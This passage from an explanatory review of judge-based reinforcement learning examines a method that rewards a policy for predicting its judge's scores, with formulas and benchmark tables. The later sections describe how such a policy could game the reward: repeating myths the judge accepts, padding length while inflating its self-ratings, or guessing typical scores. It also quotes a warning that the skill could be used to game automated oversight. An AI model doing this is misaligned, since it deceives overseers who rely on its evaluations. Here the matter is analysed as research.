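Extra computation does not explain why the ranking methods outperform the probability method. Wang and colleagues used smaller 3B judges and gave the probability method as many judge calls as the ranking methods. On AlpacaEval 2, the probability method scored 32.8 with majority voting and 30.1 with averaged probabilities, while the two ranking methods scored 36.4 and 35.8.

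The comparison with the scalar reward model is less even because only the judge was trained on the written explanations behind the human preferences. Some of the gain may therefore come from richer training data rather than from ranking.

Wang and colleagues also saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and reported the one that GPT-4o scored highest on a validation set. The RRC results therefore show how good a policy can get with rankings, but not whether it would avoid a late collapse like the one in Fu and colleagues' plain PPO run.

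### Rewarding a policy for predicting its judge

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, had the policy rate its own responses. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 160 prompts from HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. After each response, the policy scored itself from 0 to 9 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the judge scored the response on the same scale. If the policy's scores were in the right format, the reward was

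0.7 × quality + 0.3 × (1 − error/9)²

Quality is the judge's average score for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, divided by 9. The error is the average distance between the two sets of five scores. A badly formatted response receives −1.

Suppose the judge gives scores of 8, 7, 8, 4 and 5, and the policy predicted 8, 8, 8, 2 and 2. Quality is 0.85, the average prediction error is 1.2, and the reward is 0.82. If the policy instead writes a deliberately bad response and correctly predicts five zeros, its reward under these weights is only 0.3.

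Squaring the agreement term puts more pressure on small errors, although Zhang and colleagues intended it to put more pressure on large ones. The first point of error lowers the term by 0.21 and the fifth by 0.11, whereas without the square each would lower it by 0.11. The square does discourage safe guesses in the middle, as they intended. If the judge is equally likely to give 2 or 8 on every attribute, predicting 5 throughout averages 0.44 and predicting 8 throughout averages 0.56. Unlike a proper scoring rule, the formula gives a higher reward for picking a likely score than for stating the average.

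Training alternated between two phases. One used GRPO with the reward to improve the whole response. The other was supervised, and it replaced the policy's self-scores with the judge's scores and trained the policy only on those scores. The supervised phase used the policy's recent responses so that the training data matched its current writing.

#### What happened to quality and agreement

The table compares the full method with the starting model and with GRPO alone, which used about 5,000 prompts. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-5.4 chose the trained policy's response over the starting model's, with each tie counted as half a win.

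| Benchmark | Measure | Before training | GRPO alone | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | Quality | 0.788 | 0.789 | 0.792 |
| | Agreement | 0.702 | 0.716 | 0.746 |
| | Win rate | 0.500 | 0.534 | 0.592 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | Quality | 0.568 | 0.569 | 0.575 |
| | Agreement | 0.517 | 0.547 | 0.609 |
| | Win rate | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.518 |
| WildBench | Quality | 0.560 | 0.561 | 0.567 |
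| | Agreement | 0.504 | 0.541 | 0.609 |
| | Win rate | 0.500 | 0.537 | 0.581 |

Agreement improved on every benchmark. On WildBench, the change corresponds to a drop in average error from roughly 2.6 points to 2.0. Quality scores barely changed, although the judge preferred the new responses somewhat more often than the old ones. Llama-3-8B-Base, which started lower, gained more in quality, rising from 0.328 to 0.405 on WildBench.

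The supervised phase on its own made the policy's responses worse, even though it trains only on the score tokens. When Zhang and colleagues ran it without the GRPO updates, quality on Arena-Hard v2 fell from 0.568 to 0.472, with similar drops on AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench. Training on the score tokens changes weights that the policy also uses to write everything else, so GRPO had to make up for the loss in the full method.

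#### Why agreement is not accuracy

The agreement measure that Zhang and colleagues call "calibration" compares the policy's rating of its own answer with a judge's rating, not with the truth. In one of their examples, the starting model wrongly described the AK-47 as a bullpup rifle and rated its own correctness at 8, while the judge gave it 1. Learning to predict the judge's rating would help here, because the judge was right. If the judge rated a popular myth as correct, a policy could repeat the myth, predict a high score and earn almost the full reward.

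The same applies to matters of taste. If the judge adds an undeserved point for length, the policy can get a higher reward by writing longer answers and raising its self-scores to match. The self-scores still agree closely with the judge's scores, even though the writing gets worse.

A policy can also reach high agreement with a judge by learning which scores the judge usually gives. On AlpacaEval 2, the judge's quality scores averaged about 7 out of 9, so a policy that always predicted 7 for those attributes might do fairly well without telling good answers from bad. The trained policy's predictions remained accurate for responses that the judge rated very low or very high, which is some evidence that it did more than predict the average.

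Zhang and colleagues rescored the responses with two other judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the full method still scored highest on quality and agreement under both. This makes it less likely that the policy learned only GPT-5.4's quirks, but language models can share biases, and no human raters scored the trained policies' responses. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a model trained to anticipate its evaluator could use that skill to game automated oversight.
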